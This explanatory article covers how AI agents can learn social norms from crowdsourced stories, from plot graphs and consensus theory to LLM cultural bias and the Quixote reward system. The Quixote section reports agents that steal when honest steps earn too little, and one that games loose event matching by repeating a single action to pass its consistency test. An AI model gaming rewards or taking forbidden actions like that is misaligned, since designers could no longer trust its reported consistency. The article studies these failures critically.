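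Problems of this type can be very hard to solve, but a commercial solver took less than a second for each of Li's situations. This method tends to keep more arrows than smart thresholding, which helps when there are few stories but can preserve accidental orderings. Too many arrows leave hardly any room for variation, but a graph needs enough of them to rule out sequences that make no sense.

### Alternatives and steps that can be skipped

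Some events are alternatives: a customer eats in the restaurant or takes the food away. To find them, the program computes the mutual information between two events, which measures how much the presence or absence of one says about the other:

MI(A, B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) × p(b) ) ]

The mutual information of events A and B is a sum over four cases: a story contains both events, neither, only A, or only B. The program marks A and B as mutually exclusive if their mutual information exceeds a threshold, Tm, and the two "only" cases together contribute a positive amount to the sum. The second condition is necessary because events that always occur together also have high mutual information.

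In the pharmacy accounts, John phones ahead in stories 1 to 3 and waits for the medicine in stories 4 to 6. Half the stories contain only the call and half only the wait, but if the two events were independent, we would expect a quarter of each. Each half adds 0.5 × log 2, or about 0.35, to the mutual information between the events, for a total of 0.69. This is far above the threshold of 0.05 that Li used for the bank stories, so the program treats the events as mutually exclusive. Standing in line occurs in two of the three stories with a call and two of the three without, so its mutual information with the call is zero and the program finds no conflict.

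The arrow from the call to the wait now conflicts with the exclusion between them. Li treats arrows as necessary conditions, so an event can't happen until everything before it has happened. John would have to call before he could wait, but calling rules out waiting, so the wait could never happen. Li resolves this by making the call optional and the wait conditional on skipping it, so John does exactly one of the two.

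The program makes an event optional only when no other route leads to the later event. Suppose customers who didn't phone always handed over a paper prescription, and this step was mutually exclusive with the call and also led to the wait. The call would not become optional, because customers could reach the wait by handing over the prescription instead.

The finished graph for the six accounts looks like this:

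phone ahead (optional) → enter → stand in line → give name → wait for medicine (conditional) → pay and receive medicine, in either order → leave

To produce a version of the story, the program repeatedly picks an event whose preceding events have all happened, are optional or are no longer possible. After each choice it deletes whatever that choice excludes. This graph permits four versions. John either phones ahead or waits, and in each case he either pays first or receives the medicine first. He pays before leaving in all four. One version is new: none of the six tellers described a customer who didn't phone and who received the medicine before paying. (Quixote later writes out such versions as a trajectory tree.)

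All four versions also include standing in line, which stories 3 and 6 never mention. Because nothing excludes that step, the graph makes it compulsory. This is wrong if those two tellers imagined an empty shop rather than leaving out the line, and the program can't distinguish the two cases.

### The bank-robbery graph

Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl (2012), in *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives*, applied the method to 60 stories about a robber named John and a bank teller named Sally. They set the minimum cluster size to 4, Tp to 0.6 and Tm to 0.05, and corrected the clusters by hand. The resulting graph has 31 events. At one point John either pulls out a gun or hands Sally a note. If he pulls out the gun, the program deletes the note event and several events that follow from it. It also deletes the optional event "Sally greets John", because the time for greetings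 has passed.

A brute-force search found at least 149,148 different sequences in this graph, and Li reports more than a million for a later version. The first graph wrongly allowed John to give Sally the bag before he showed his gun, and wrongly treated "John demands money" and "Sally gives John bag" as alternatives.

Nothing in the graph marks robbery as wrong, so a designer who wants an agent to learn good conduct from such graphs has to choose situations where people normally behave well.

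Commissioning the stories for a graph is fairly cheap. In Li's experience, a situation with 40 to 50 events needed 60 to 80 stories, at a total cost of roughly $36 to $80. The group had first estimated that it would need about 40 stories.

### How well the graphs match people's expectations

Li tested the order of events in the movie-date graph with 144 crowd workers. Each worker saw seven pairs of events and said which event in each pair was more likely to come first, or that they couldn't tell. Two of the seven pairs had an obvious order, to catch workers who clicked at random. The sample contained 30 pairs joined directly by an arrow and 29 pairs that the smart-thresholding graph left unordered. The table shows how often the workers agreed with each graph.

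| Pairs of events | Smart thresholding | Constrained optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Joined by an arrow | 70% | 70% |
| Left unordered by the graph | 28% | 34% |
| Workers unanimous | 76% | 88% |

Random guessing would score 33%. When an arrow joined two events and the workers were unanimous, they agreed with both graphs every time, so an arrow is good evidence of a shared expectation. A missing arrow is much weaker evidence that the order doesn't matter, because the workers often preferred one order where the graph had none. This may be partly because the question asked which order was more likely, not whether both were possible.

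These scores are probably higher than the full system would achieve, because Li built the graphs from the hand-made clusters. With the program's own clusters, some events would contain the wrong sentences, and the counts of which event came first would be less reliable.

*Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (2013) reports that the system's stories were comparable in quality to simple stories by untrained people. Li's thesis shows in more detail where this holds, measuring quality by corrections instead of ratings. In the study, 450 people edited bank-robbery stories until they found them coherent. Some edited the crowd's original stories, others sequences from the graph, and others random lists of the graph's events.

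| Average per story | Written by people | From the graph | Random events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in events | 12.8 | 23.1 | 23.0 |
| Events added | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Events deleted | 0.30 | 0.76 | 2.29 |
| Events moved | 0.57 | 4.88 | 14.67 |

The number of events added to human stories and graph stories did not differ significantly, so the graph stories seem to omit essential steps no more often than the human ones. Two events, "wait in line" and "open door", accounted for 64.5% of the extra deletions, though only 6 and 9 of the 60 original stories, respectively, mentioned them. Without these two events, the editors deleted about as much from the graph stories as from the human stories (0.27 against 0.28). As with the compulsory queue in the pharmacy example, a step that few tellers mention becomes a regular part of the generated story.

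Order was a clear weakness. Even after allowing for length, the editors moved events about five times as often in the graph's stories as in people's. Some of these moves were probably matters of taste, and 32.3% of them produced an order the graph also allowed. Li suspected that some editors made unnecessary changes to be sure of being paid. But that incentive applied to the human stories too, so it can't easily explain the whole difference. The graph's stories can fairly be called "comparable in quality" for the events they contain, but not for the order of those events.

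Many mistakes occur at the beginning of the graph because tellers start their stories at different points. Some movie-date stories open at home and others at the cinema, so there is little evidence about the early events. Guzdial, Harrison and colleagues describe one result in *Crowdsourcing Open Interactive Narrative*, where John can meet Sally at the cinema and then have to drive to her house before the story continues.

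Commissioned stories also show reporting bias. Li noticed that people mentioned either finding a table or sitting down, but seldom both, because one obviously leads to the other. Li then used this pair in the instructions as an example of what not to omit, with limited effect. Such omissions could also cause errors in the test for mutual exclusion, because two steps that people seldom mention together look much like two steps that never happen together.

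Other limits come from the form of the graph. It can't represent repeated events, and it doesn't distinguish simultaneous events from events that can happen in either order. It also doesn't include causes, so it can show that customers pay before leaving but not why they pay. Even so, a graph can help a program infer what a storyteller left out. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Purdy and Riedl used plot graphs to draw inferences from stories much faster than a baseline method, without a significant loss of accuracy.

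A current language model could plausibly replace the first part of this method. It could judge directly whether two sentences describe the same step, which would make the parser and WordNet unnecessary. It could also split ordinary prose into single events, so tellers would not need such strict writing rules. There is less reason to replace the counting of orders and exclusions, which is already fast and lets a designer trace every arrow back to particular stories.

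## What agreement between accounts filters out, and whose agreement it is

Scheherazade discards the sentences that fit no cluster. This relies on Li's explicit assumption that people mention the important events of a situation more often than the unimportant ones. Untrained crowd workers also write about odd incidents and describe the surroundings. In the 60 bank-robbery stories, Li counted 160 sentences that belonged to no event.

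### How many mentions are enough

A minimum number of mentions works because people who write independently seldom come up with the same odd detail. If each of n tellers has a probability p of mentioning an event, the probability that exactly k of them mention it is:

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Suppose 60 people describe a visit to the pharmacy, and the program keeps an event only if at least four of them mention it. If 2% of people would mention a customer dropping his change, this event will appear in 1.2 of the 60 stories on average and get into the graph 3.2% of the time. If 20% would mention waiting for the medicine, it will appear in 12 stories on average, and the program will leave it out 0.1% of the time.

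However, a collection of stories contains many different odd details. If there were 100 of them, and each teller had a 2% chance of including any given one, the 60 stories would contain about 120 odd sentences, which is fewer than Li found in the bank stories. About three of the 100 details would still become events.

A designer who wants fewer false events can raise the minimum, but the program then loses more real ones:

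| Minimum mentions | Chance of keeping an event that 2% mention | Chance of losing an event that 10% mention | Chance of losing an event that 20% mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.8% | 1.4% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 5.3% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 75.2% | 6.7% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 92.7% | 21.3% |

Requiring at least eight mentions removes nearly all the odd details, but it also loses three-quarters of the events that 10% of people mention. Some of these are real steps, such as waiting in line, which appeared in 6 of the 60 bank stories. Bower and colleagues used a threshold of a quarter, which would require 15 mentions in 60 stories and give the program about a four-in-five chance of losing an event that 20% of people mention. Which mistake is worse depends on the use. A false event adds a pointless step to a routine, while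 losing a real one may mean the agent never learns a courtesy.

Collecting more stories helps only if the minimum rises too. With 200 stories and a minimum of four, 57% of the 2% details would pass. With a minimum of 14, roughly the same proportion as four in 60, fewer than 0.01% would pass, and the chance of losing a 10% event would fall from 13.7% to about 6%.

These figures hold only if the program recognises every mention. If its clustering misses four in ten mentions, an event that 20% of people mention is counted as if only 12% did, and the chance of losing it rises from 0.1% to 6%.

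### Inferring the answers and the reliability of each informant

A minimum count gives every teller the same weight, although some know a situation much better than others. Anthropologists face a similar problem when they question people about an unfamiliar culture, because they know neither the correct answers nor which informants to trust. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both from the informants' agreement alone. The University of Manchester's *cultural consensus analysis* compares this to losing the answer key to a test and recovering it from the students' answers.

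The theory gives each informant i a competence, D_i, which is the probability that the informant knows the answer to a question. An informant who doesn't know guesses among the L possible answers. The probability of a correct answer is therefore D_i + (1 − D_i) / L. Two informants can agree because both know the answer, because one knows it and the other guesses it, or because both make the same guess. Adding up these cases gives:

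probability that i and j agree = D_i × D_j + (1 − D_i × D_j) / L

The researcher can observe how often each pair agrees, M_ij, and solve for the product of their competences:

D_i × D_j = (L × M_ij − 1) / (L − 1)

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara answer a long list of true-or-false questions about pharmacies. Ann and Bob agree on 78% of them, Ann and Cara on 70%, and Bob and Cara on 67.5%. With L = 2, the products of their competences are 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35. Multiplying the two products that involve Ann and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence, 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35 = 0.64. Her competence is therefore 0.8, which makes Bob's 0.7 and Cara's 0.5. The calculation doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers. With more than three informants there are more equations than unknowns, so the researcher looks for the competences that best fit all the pairs.

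The competences then determine how much each answer counts. If there is no prior reason to favour either answer to a true-or-false question, each informant's answer multiplies the odds in its favour by (1 + D) / (1 − D). This factor is 9 for Ann, about 5.7 for Bob and 3 for Cara. If Ann says "true" and the others say "false", the odds are 17 to 9 for "false", or about 65%. In an example from Romney and colleagues, the answer of a student with an estimated competence of 0.91 almost exactly balanced the opposing answers of three others with 0.37, 0.77 and 0.13.

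The method depends on three assumptions:

- all the informants share one answer key;
- given that key, they answer independently, so they agree only because each of them knows or guesses the same answer;
- each informant has the same competence on every question.

In simulations, fairly large violations of the last assumption did little harm. The other two matter more.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences they inferred from agreement correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the method found the correct answer to 39 questions. Even with only four students, two good and two poor, it got 37 right, and the four students had split evenly on the three questions it got wrong.

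The theory also lets researchers check whether informants share an answer key. If they do, one underlying factor should account for most of the pattern of agreement, and every informant should be positively related to it. In Guatemala, 24 people classified 27 diseases as contagious or not. One factor explained 69% of the variation in their agreement and the next explained 8%, so they evidently shared a set of beliefs. When people classified the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 informants were negatively related to the first. Romney and colleagues found no shared key among the remaining 12 either. They concluded that these people had no coherent common belief about hot and cold remedies, even though a majority vote would have produced an answer for every disease.

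Stories don't fit cultural consensus theory directly. A later guide, *Cultural consensus theory*, restricts the formal model to questions with a fixed set of answers, and a storyteller who doesn't mention queueing hasn't answered "no" to a question about queues. But a designer could turn the extracted events into yes-or-no questions, ask the storytellers, and check whether one factor explains their answers. This would show whether the 60 stories describe one routine or several, which a minimum count can't show.

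### Errors that more agreement does not fix

The filter counts mentions, so it can't correct reporting bias. If every customer queues but only 2% of the people telling the story mention it, the program will discard the queue as often as the dropped change.

Shared mistakes cause similar trouble for consensus theory. The 41 students got only one question wrong as a group, when most of them said that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. The theory allows for informants who guess when they don't know the answer, but not for informants who believe something false, so it treats a popular mistake as knowledge. Romney and colleagues accepted that nobody can guard against such errors completely.

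Tellers who copy from the same source can also add false events, which is now a practical problem for anyone who pays people to write. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) paid people to write the morals of stories and told them not to use AI. The researchers still discarded and replaced about 12% of the morals because they looked too much like language model output, though they acknowledged that some may have been people's own work. If 12% of 60 pharmacy stories came from one chat model, seven stories would have a common source, and any odd detail in all seven would pass a minimum of four. Consensus theory could make this worse, because people who copy from one source agree on nearly everything and may therefore appear highly competent.

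Even slight dependence between accounts reduces the value of a large collection. A standard formula for the effective number of independent accounts is n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ], where ρ is the average correlation between accounts. With 60 stories and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 9. Sixty stories from a single language model are therefore a poor substitute for stories from 60 people, because comparing them would filter out the model's random errors but not the patterns that recur across its stories.

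The filter can also remove conduct that is accurately reported and acceptable if it belongs to a minority. Suppose the members of one community always ask for a pharmacist of their own sex, always mention this, and make up 5% of the population the storytellers come from. With 60 stories and a minimum of four mentions, the program drops the practice about two times in three. With 200 stories and a minimum of 14, it does so about seven times in eight. The larger collection removes the practice more often for the same reason that it was better at removing odd details.

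A designer who knows about the community can collect its stories separately and build a second graph. Consensus theory would treat the two groups as having different answer keys. But its check may not reveal a small group that differs from the majority on only a few questions, so someone has to think to look for it.

### When common conduct is wrong

In the hospital garage that Cialdini and colleagues studied, 41% of visitors dropped a handbill when the floor was already dirty. If 60 such visitors described their visits honestly, about 25 accounts would include littering, far above every minimum in the table. A stricter minimum would probably make the result worse, because it would remove the rare mention of picking up somebody else's handbill and keep the littering.

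A count measures only the descriptive norm, which is a serious objection to learning conduct from frequency. The objection applies to any vice common enough for many tellers to report, such as speeding or telling small lies.

Agreement can still measure approval if a researcher asks people what they approve of. Romney and colleagues mention a study of which methods of child discipline people considered appropriate. How closely a person matched the group's shared view helped predict whether the family used corporal punishment. Stories mostly record what happened, so a program has to infer what the tellers thought of it.

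The best reply to the objection extends Riedl's remark about the punishment of villains. Stories often show approval or disapproval through outcomes and reactions. If angry looks or feelings of shame follow the same act in many accounts, they can pass the same filter as the act. A program that connected these reactions to the act could learn both that the act is common and that people dislike it.

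The two bank-robbery stories that Li prints show both the promise and the difficulty of learning from outcomes. In one, Sally starts to cry when John demands the money, and the police arrive and handcuff him. In the other, John thanks Sally for the bag and walks out of the bank. Outcomes would have to be averaged over many stories to reveal much about robbery, and a plot graph stores the crying and the arrest as events like any others. The evidence is probably weakest for small offences that nobody thinks to ban, because stories about them lack the obvious ending that a robbery story has, and someone who pushes in front of a queue usually just gets served sooner.

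Readers also disagree about what an outcome means. Wu and Piper cite Aesop's fable in which a hardworking ant refuses to share its food with a grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those who have plenty should share. They agree that the grasshopper went hungry, but they would teach a machine opposite opinions of the ant. Partly for this reason, other researchers have collected stories with the good and bad conduct labeled directly by people.

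### Who the tellers are

Li describes crowd stories as a source of cultural conventions "as consensus among members of a society", but does not say which society. In describing how the stories were collected, Li gives the pay and the writing rules but not the workers' ages, countries or backgrounds. The workers were anonymous people able and willing to write 10 to 20 simple English sentences for 60 cents to a dollar. Li also rejected stories that broke too many of the rules, so people who found the format difficult had less influence on the graphs.

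This probably makes little difference to a graph of a fast-food meal. It could matter much more for two of Li's other situations, a date at the cinema and a marriage proposal. Who pays for the tickets and whether anyone asks the parents first depend on where the storytellers live.

Researchers can tell whose norms they have collected if they ask people to interpret stories from their own country, whereas an anonymous pool of annotators makes this impossible. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) took film plots from several countries and had annotators from each country write three to five norms for every plot. GPT-4 did the same task, with and without instructions to consider the culture.

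### How well language models represent different cultures

Language models learn from text by far more people than Li could hire, so they might know how norms vary. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested this against a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants used a scale from −2.5 to 2.5 to rate 150 scenarios, each of which placed one of 15 behaviours, such as talking or kissing, in one of 10 situations. The researchers asked four models, five times each, to predict every scenario's average rating in each society.

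| Model | Spread between societies, compared with the survey | Average correlation with the survey across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

The models' ratings differed between societies less than half as much as people's ratings did. The models were also poor at predicting which societies would be more tolerant of a given behaviour. Within each society, they spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did, so a general preference for moderate answers does not fully explain the small differences between societies.

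The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences when a behaviour might seem vulgar, but they call this explanation provisional because they studied only 15 behaviours. If they are right, the pattern is another case of reporting bias.

Asking in the local language helped a little. But Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between their answers, whether asked in English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three models gave answers closest to their own predictions for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. When those answers were compared with what people had actually said in the survey, the United States ranked only between 4th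 and 24th closest of the 90 societies.

The survey's sample is skewed too, towards young people and students. On average, students made up 70% of the participants in a society, and the average age was 28. Students' ratings were nearly identical to those of the full samples, but this is expected because most of the participants were students. The survey's results on three broad values, such as belief in God, are better evidence for it because they had correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 with nationally representative surveys. The survey is therefore a reasonable benchmark, but it can't show what older people in these societies think.

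Eriksson and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which models estimated everyday American norms better than most human participants. The models seem to be much better at estimating what is typical in one well-documented society than how societies differ.

Wu and Piper found a similar pattern with stories. They took the plot summary of one novel from each of 14 countries, machine-translated each summary into 14 languages, and had three people write a moral for each version, for a total of 588 morals. People who shared a language wrote only slightly more similar morals than people who did not. The difference was 0.011 on a similarity score that averaged 0.42 across languages, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the disagreement in this test was between individuals, and culture accounted for little of it, if any.

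Morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash resembled people's morals more closely than people's morals resembled one another. Readers also preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones. But both models' morals varied much less across languages than people's did. GPT-4o's moral for one story included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. Wu and Piper also had models label the values behind each moral. Common values such as security and benevolence appeared even more often in the models' morals than in people's, while rarer ones such as power and hedonism appeared less often.

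One would expect these results from models that stay close to the average of many readers. The average moral can be a good one, and readers may like it best, but a collection of average morals leaves out most of what individual readers thought. Both models are older than those Eriksson and colleagues tested, so newer models may do better.

### How training on one view can remove others

Some of the lost variety may come from the training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by controlling which view the training favoured. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers, at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained separate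 copies of three models towards each end of each dimension, then tested the copies on questions that were not in their training.

They measured three things: which answer a model chose when nobody specified a view, whether it could follow either view when asked to, and whether it could recognise which answer expressed which view. The results for Llama-3.1, averaged over 12 training runs, were:

| | Before training | After training |
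|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained view by default | 50% | 100% |
| Follows either view when asked | 88% | 0.9% |
| Recognises both views | 76% | 11% |

The starting value is 50% because the researchers trained one copy towards each end. The effect carried over to questions about work and family, which they had left out of the training. A developer might well want a model to have a default, but it is surprising that the model could hardly choose the other answer even when given a description of that view and instructions to follow it.

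Dierking and colleagues found a smaller loss when the model wrote answers in its own words. Its ability to argue for the untrained view fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, so it still leaned the way it had been told to. A little further training on recognising the two views brought both recognition and the ability to follow them back above 90%, and left the default mostly unchanged. The model apparently still had the knowledge, although some of the recovery may have come from the close similarity in wording between the recognition questions and the test.

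Their mathematics also shows how a small majority can become a near-total one. In training that maximises a reward while keeping the model close to its original behaviour, the ideal result changes the odds between two answers as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(β × Δ)

Here Δ is the difference in reward between the answers, and β sets how strongly the training favours reward over staying close to the original model. Suppose the original model chooses answers A and B equally often, and 55% of raters prefer A. A standard reward model fitted to these choices gives A an advantage of log(55/45), or about 0.2. With β = 1, the trained model would choose A 55% of the time, the same share as the raters. With β = 5 it would choose A 73% of the time, and with β = 20, 98%. Strong training can therefore almost remove a view that 45% of raters hold, a much larger minority than the 5% of tellers whose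 practice a minimum number of mentions can remove.

These experiments used multiple-choice questions written by GPT-4, not stories, and each training run deliberately favoured one view. Companies train their models on many values at once, so the losses in deployed systems may be much smaller. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. But all 12 Llama-3.1 runs showed the same pattern, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

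As a remedy, Dierking and colleagues propose that developers specify how often each view should appear in a model's answers and penalise the model when it departs from those proportions. In theory, any view given a positive share in the target keeps some share of the answers, however large β becomes. In two preliminary tests, the method moved a model closer to its target on one dimension while the model learned to favour one side of a second dimension. The developer still has to choose the proportions. Counts from stories could supply them only if the tellers were representative of the people the model will serve.

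## Turning the shared pattern into a reward for an agent

A plot graph describes what usually happens in a pharmacy, but a reinforcement learning agent needs a numerical reward to learn from. Quixote, which Harrison and Riedl built on top of Scheherazade, turns the graph into a reward function. It lists the versions of the story that the graph allows, arranges them in a trajectory tree, and matches their events to actions the agent can take. It then rewards the agent for moving along the tree, and the agent uses Q-learning to search for the policy with the highest total reward.

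### A tree of acceptable stories

Each path through a trajectory tree, from the root to a leaf, is one acceptable version of the story. Harrison and colleagues add the versions one at a time. For each version, the program starts at the root and takes the events in order. If the current node already has a child for the next event, the program moves to that child. Otherwise it creates one. The four versions of the pharmacy story worked out earlier contain 28 events but need only 20 nodes, because some of them begin in the same way:

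- phone ahead → enter → stand in line → give name, and then either
  - pay → receive medicine → leave, or
  - receive medicine → pay → leave
- enter → stand in line → give name → wait for medicine, and then either
  - pay → receive medicine → leave, or
  - receive medicine → pay → leave

"Leave" has four nodes because a node stands for everything that has happened so far, as well as for the latest event.

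Quixote makes the agent's position in the tree part of the agent's state. Otherwise, the agent could collect the same reward forever. For example, if entering the pharmacy earned 2 points and every other action lost 1, the agent could gain a point each time it walked in and out. Quixote prevents this by rewarding only the children of the current node. Once the agent has entered, it has to stand in line to earn more, and it loses a point if it enters again.

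The tree also lets the agent keep track of earlier events. In Q-learning, the agent chooses actions based only on the current state, and a shop looks the same whether or not the customer phoned ahead. The position in the tree records whether the call was made, so the agent can follow a story in which early events affect later ones.

Adding the tree gives the agent a larger problem to solve. If the shop has 1,000 possible states, a tree with 20 nodes and a root produces up to 21,000 combinations of shop state and tree position. Harrison and colleagues accepted the longer training because a designer needs to do it only once for each environment.

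### Matching events to actions

The storytellers don't know what the agent can do, so Quixote has to work out which of its actions corresponds to which event in the stories. Each action has a short label in ordinary words. The program converts every word into a vector, a list of numbers, using word2vec, a tool that gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. It adds up the vectors in each sentence and each label, and then computes:

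sim(E, A) = (1 / n) × Σ cos(e, A), over the n sentences e in event E

The cosine, cos(e, A), is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula gives the average cosine between an action's label and the sentences in an event cluster. If three sentences about receiving the medicine have cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with the label "take medicine", the similarity is 0.8.

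Any action that scores above a chosen threshold matches the event, so one event can have several matching actions. In the fullest version of Harrison and colleagues' system, the program goes through every plot (their word for a cleaned version of the story) and deletes the events that match no action before it builds the tree.

Adding up vectors discards word order. "John gives Sally the bag" and "Sally gives John the bag" have the same sum, so the formula can't distinguish them. Scheherazade compares grammatical relations partly to keep such sentences apart, but this step of Quixote loses the distinction.

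### Setting the rewards

Harrison and colleagues describe two ways of weighting the reward for an event. One multiplies a base reward by the similarity of the match, so weaker matches earn less. With a base of 2, a match of 0.8 earns 1.6 points. The agent loses 1 point for every action that does not advance the plot.

The other weighting multiplies the base by the share of stories that contain the event, on the theory that tellers mention important events more often. With a base of 10, an event in 45 of 60 stories earns 7.5 points. This weighting carries reporting bias into the reward. Only 6 of the 60 bank-robbery stories mentioned waiting in line, so waiting would earn 1 point.

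The tree limits the damage when every version includes the line, because an agent that skips it can't reach any later node and loses all the rewards that follow. Optional steps aren't protected this way, because the tree also has a branch without them. The agent takes an optional step only if the reward makes up for the extra effort and delay.

Rewarding every event also favours long stories. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an equal reward r for each event, the discounted total of future rewards is always less than 10r. An extra event that takes one action adds r and delays the later rewards by a step, which reduces their total by less than r. Other things being equal, the agent will therefore choose the version of an outing with the most events the tree allows, which may not be the most common version.

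Harrison and colleagues knew of no general method for choosing the base reward and used values that worked in each environment. The choice matters because the agent can leave the story whenever doing something else earns more reward. This is useful if the usual route is blocked, but it also lets the agent steal when the reward for honest steps is too small, as some tests in their simulated pharmacy showed. In a comment reproduced in a forum post, *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl said that Quixote had not learned "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating its stories.

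Inverse reinforcement learning also derives a reward function from examples, but it looks for the one that best explains what the demonstrators did. Harrison and Riedl treat the stories as the boundaries of acceptable behaviour, without trying to explain or reproduce every one, and let the agent choose whichever version suits its environment. This makes sense when the tellers have never seen that environment. But it also means that the designer's settings determine the size of each reward, so the rewards don't measure how much the tellers valued each step.

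### Robbery World

Harrison and colleagues tried the whole system on the 60 bank-robbery stories that Li and colleagues had collected. In one of them, John shows Sally his gun, demands the money, gets it and leaves. Sally calls the police, who catch him, and a court convicts him.

Robbery World is a simulated bank with three characters: John the robber, Sally the teller, and the police. The objects are a cash register, a bag, a note, a gun, a revolver and the money. Characters can be inside or outside the bank, and they can move, give and take things, draw or show a weapon, shoot one another, open the register and stash the money. Sally can also press an alarm or call the police, and the police can arrive and arrest someone. A single policy controls all three characters, choosing one of 97 actions at a time. The scenario ends when John leaves with the money, when the police arrest him, or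 when he dies.

The agent trained for 500,000 episodes. At first it chose actions at random 80% of the time, and it did so less often as training went on. Harrison and colleagues then checked whether its best sequence of actions was consistent with the stories, that is, whether it matched one of the plots used in training.

The researchers first trained two agents without stories. The first received a reward for reaching any ending, and it had the police arrive at once and arrest John before he took the money. The second received a reward only if John left with the money, and it had him walk in, open the register, take the money and walk out. Neither policy was consistent with the stories. The first skipped everything before the arrest, and in the second John never dealt with Sally or the police, although he does in every story.

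Cleaning the 60 stories produced about 350,000 plots, most of which differed only in the order of events. When the researchers matched events to actions by hand, Quixote learned a consistent policy. They then let the program do the matching with three different thresholds:

| Similarity threshold | Plots left | Nodes in the tree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | Consistent; a robbery without police |
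| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Consistent; close to the result of matching by hand |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | Consistent, but odd |

Strict matching shrinks the tree because it deletes so many events that most plots become identical. The agent can still learn some of the deleted events. At a threshold of 0.7, the program found no match for Sally taking the money from the register or for the police arriving, but the agent learned both actions, presumably because it needed them to reach later events.

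### Why the odd policy passed

At a threshold of 0.6, the program made false matches between plot events and actions. Nothing a character can do in Robbery World reasonably corresponds to "John sees Sally", but the program accepted any action that scored above 0.6. For many plot events, the action it rewarded was John showing Sally his gun. If one easy action completes many events and each event earns a reward, repeating that action probably earns the most reward.

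The policy still counted as consistent because the test follows the agent's path through the tree, and the faulty matches determined which events counted as completed. A wrong match affects the reward and the test in the same way, so the test can't detect it. Harrison and colleagues thought most people would find the behaviour unnatural, and asking viewers would have been a better test.

Strict matching made the test easier in a different way. At a threshold of 0.8, none of the police's actions matched an event, so the police events disappeared from the plots. A robbery where no police came then counted as consistent with the stories. The baselines faced a harder test, because Harrison and colleagues assumed perfect matching when they judged the first one. The finding that every Quixote policy was consistent is therefore good evidence that the rewards steer the agent through the tree, but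 weak evidence that the agent behaves as the tellers described.

### Learning to rob a bank properly

Even with perfect matching, Quixote trained its characters to rob a bank. The first baseline, in which the police arrest John before he takes anything, was the best policy in the study by ordinary moral standards, but it failed the test.

Harrison and colleagues intended this, because they wanted believable characters for video games, and a game about a robbery needs a robber. But the same algorithm produces both the robber and the honest customer, because it rewards agents for following its stories whether or not the characters in them behave well.

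Some of the robbery stories end badly for John, but Quixote can't use this information. It rewards any character's action that advances the plot, so when the police arrest John at the right point in the story, the agent earns points for the arrest just as it did for the theft. The conviction has no counterpart among the 97 actions, so it is left out. The penalties carry no moral information either, since shooting Sally and walking through the door each lose the agent 1 point when they aren't part of the plot.

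Riedl's reply, also reported in Science Friday's *How Do You Teach a Robot Right From Wrong?*, is that antiheroes are a small minority. That can't help here, because all 60 stories are about a robbery. It might help if a program learned from every story about a bank, since most visits to a bank are honest. But Quixote needs stories about one situation, so somebody has to decide whether "visiting a bank" and "robbing a bank" are the same situation.

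Georgia Tech's 2016 news release overstated what the algorithm does. It said Quixote learns that it will earn a reward "whenever it acts like the protagonist in a story" instead of acting randomly or like the antagonist. The part about acting randomly is fair, since actions outside the plot lose the agent a point. But Quixote has no representation of a protagonist or an antagonist. Its tree contains events, and in Robbery World one policy acts for the robber, his victim and the police, and earns rewards for all three.

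In a story about collecting a prescription, the customer performs nearly every event, so an agent that follows the plot also acts like the protagonist. Riedl described the protagonists of fiction as enacting the values of their culture, but in the robbery story the main character is John, the robber, who is a clear exception. To do what the release claimed, a program would need to identify which character readers are meant to side with.

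### Learning from a single story

*Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) takes a different approach that needs only one story. Its agents play text games, in which a program describes the surroundings in words and the player types short commands. Before training, a language tool turns the story into a knowledge graph, a set of facts in the form (subject, relation, object). "I drink coffee in the kitchen" becomes (You, DRINK, coffee) and (You, in, kitchen). As the agent plays, it builds a second graph of the game world by answering questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?"

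The agent earns extra reward when its own graph gains a fact that is also in the story's graph:

r′ = r + α × r_s + β × r_e

Here r is the game's score, r_s is a fixed amount for each newly matching fact, and r_e rewards the agent for discovering new facts. The constants α and β weight the two extra rewards. Facts that the agent can never match, such as those about coffee in a game that has none, add no reward.

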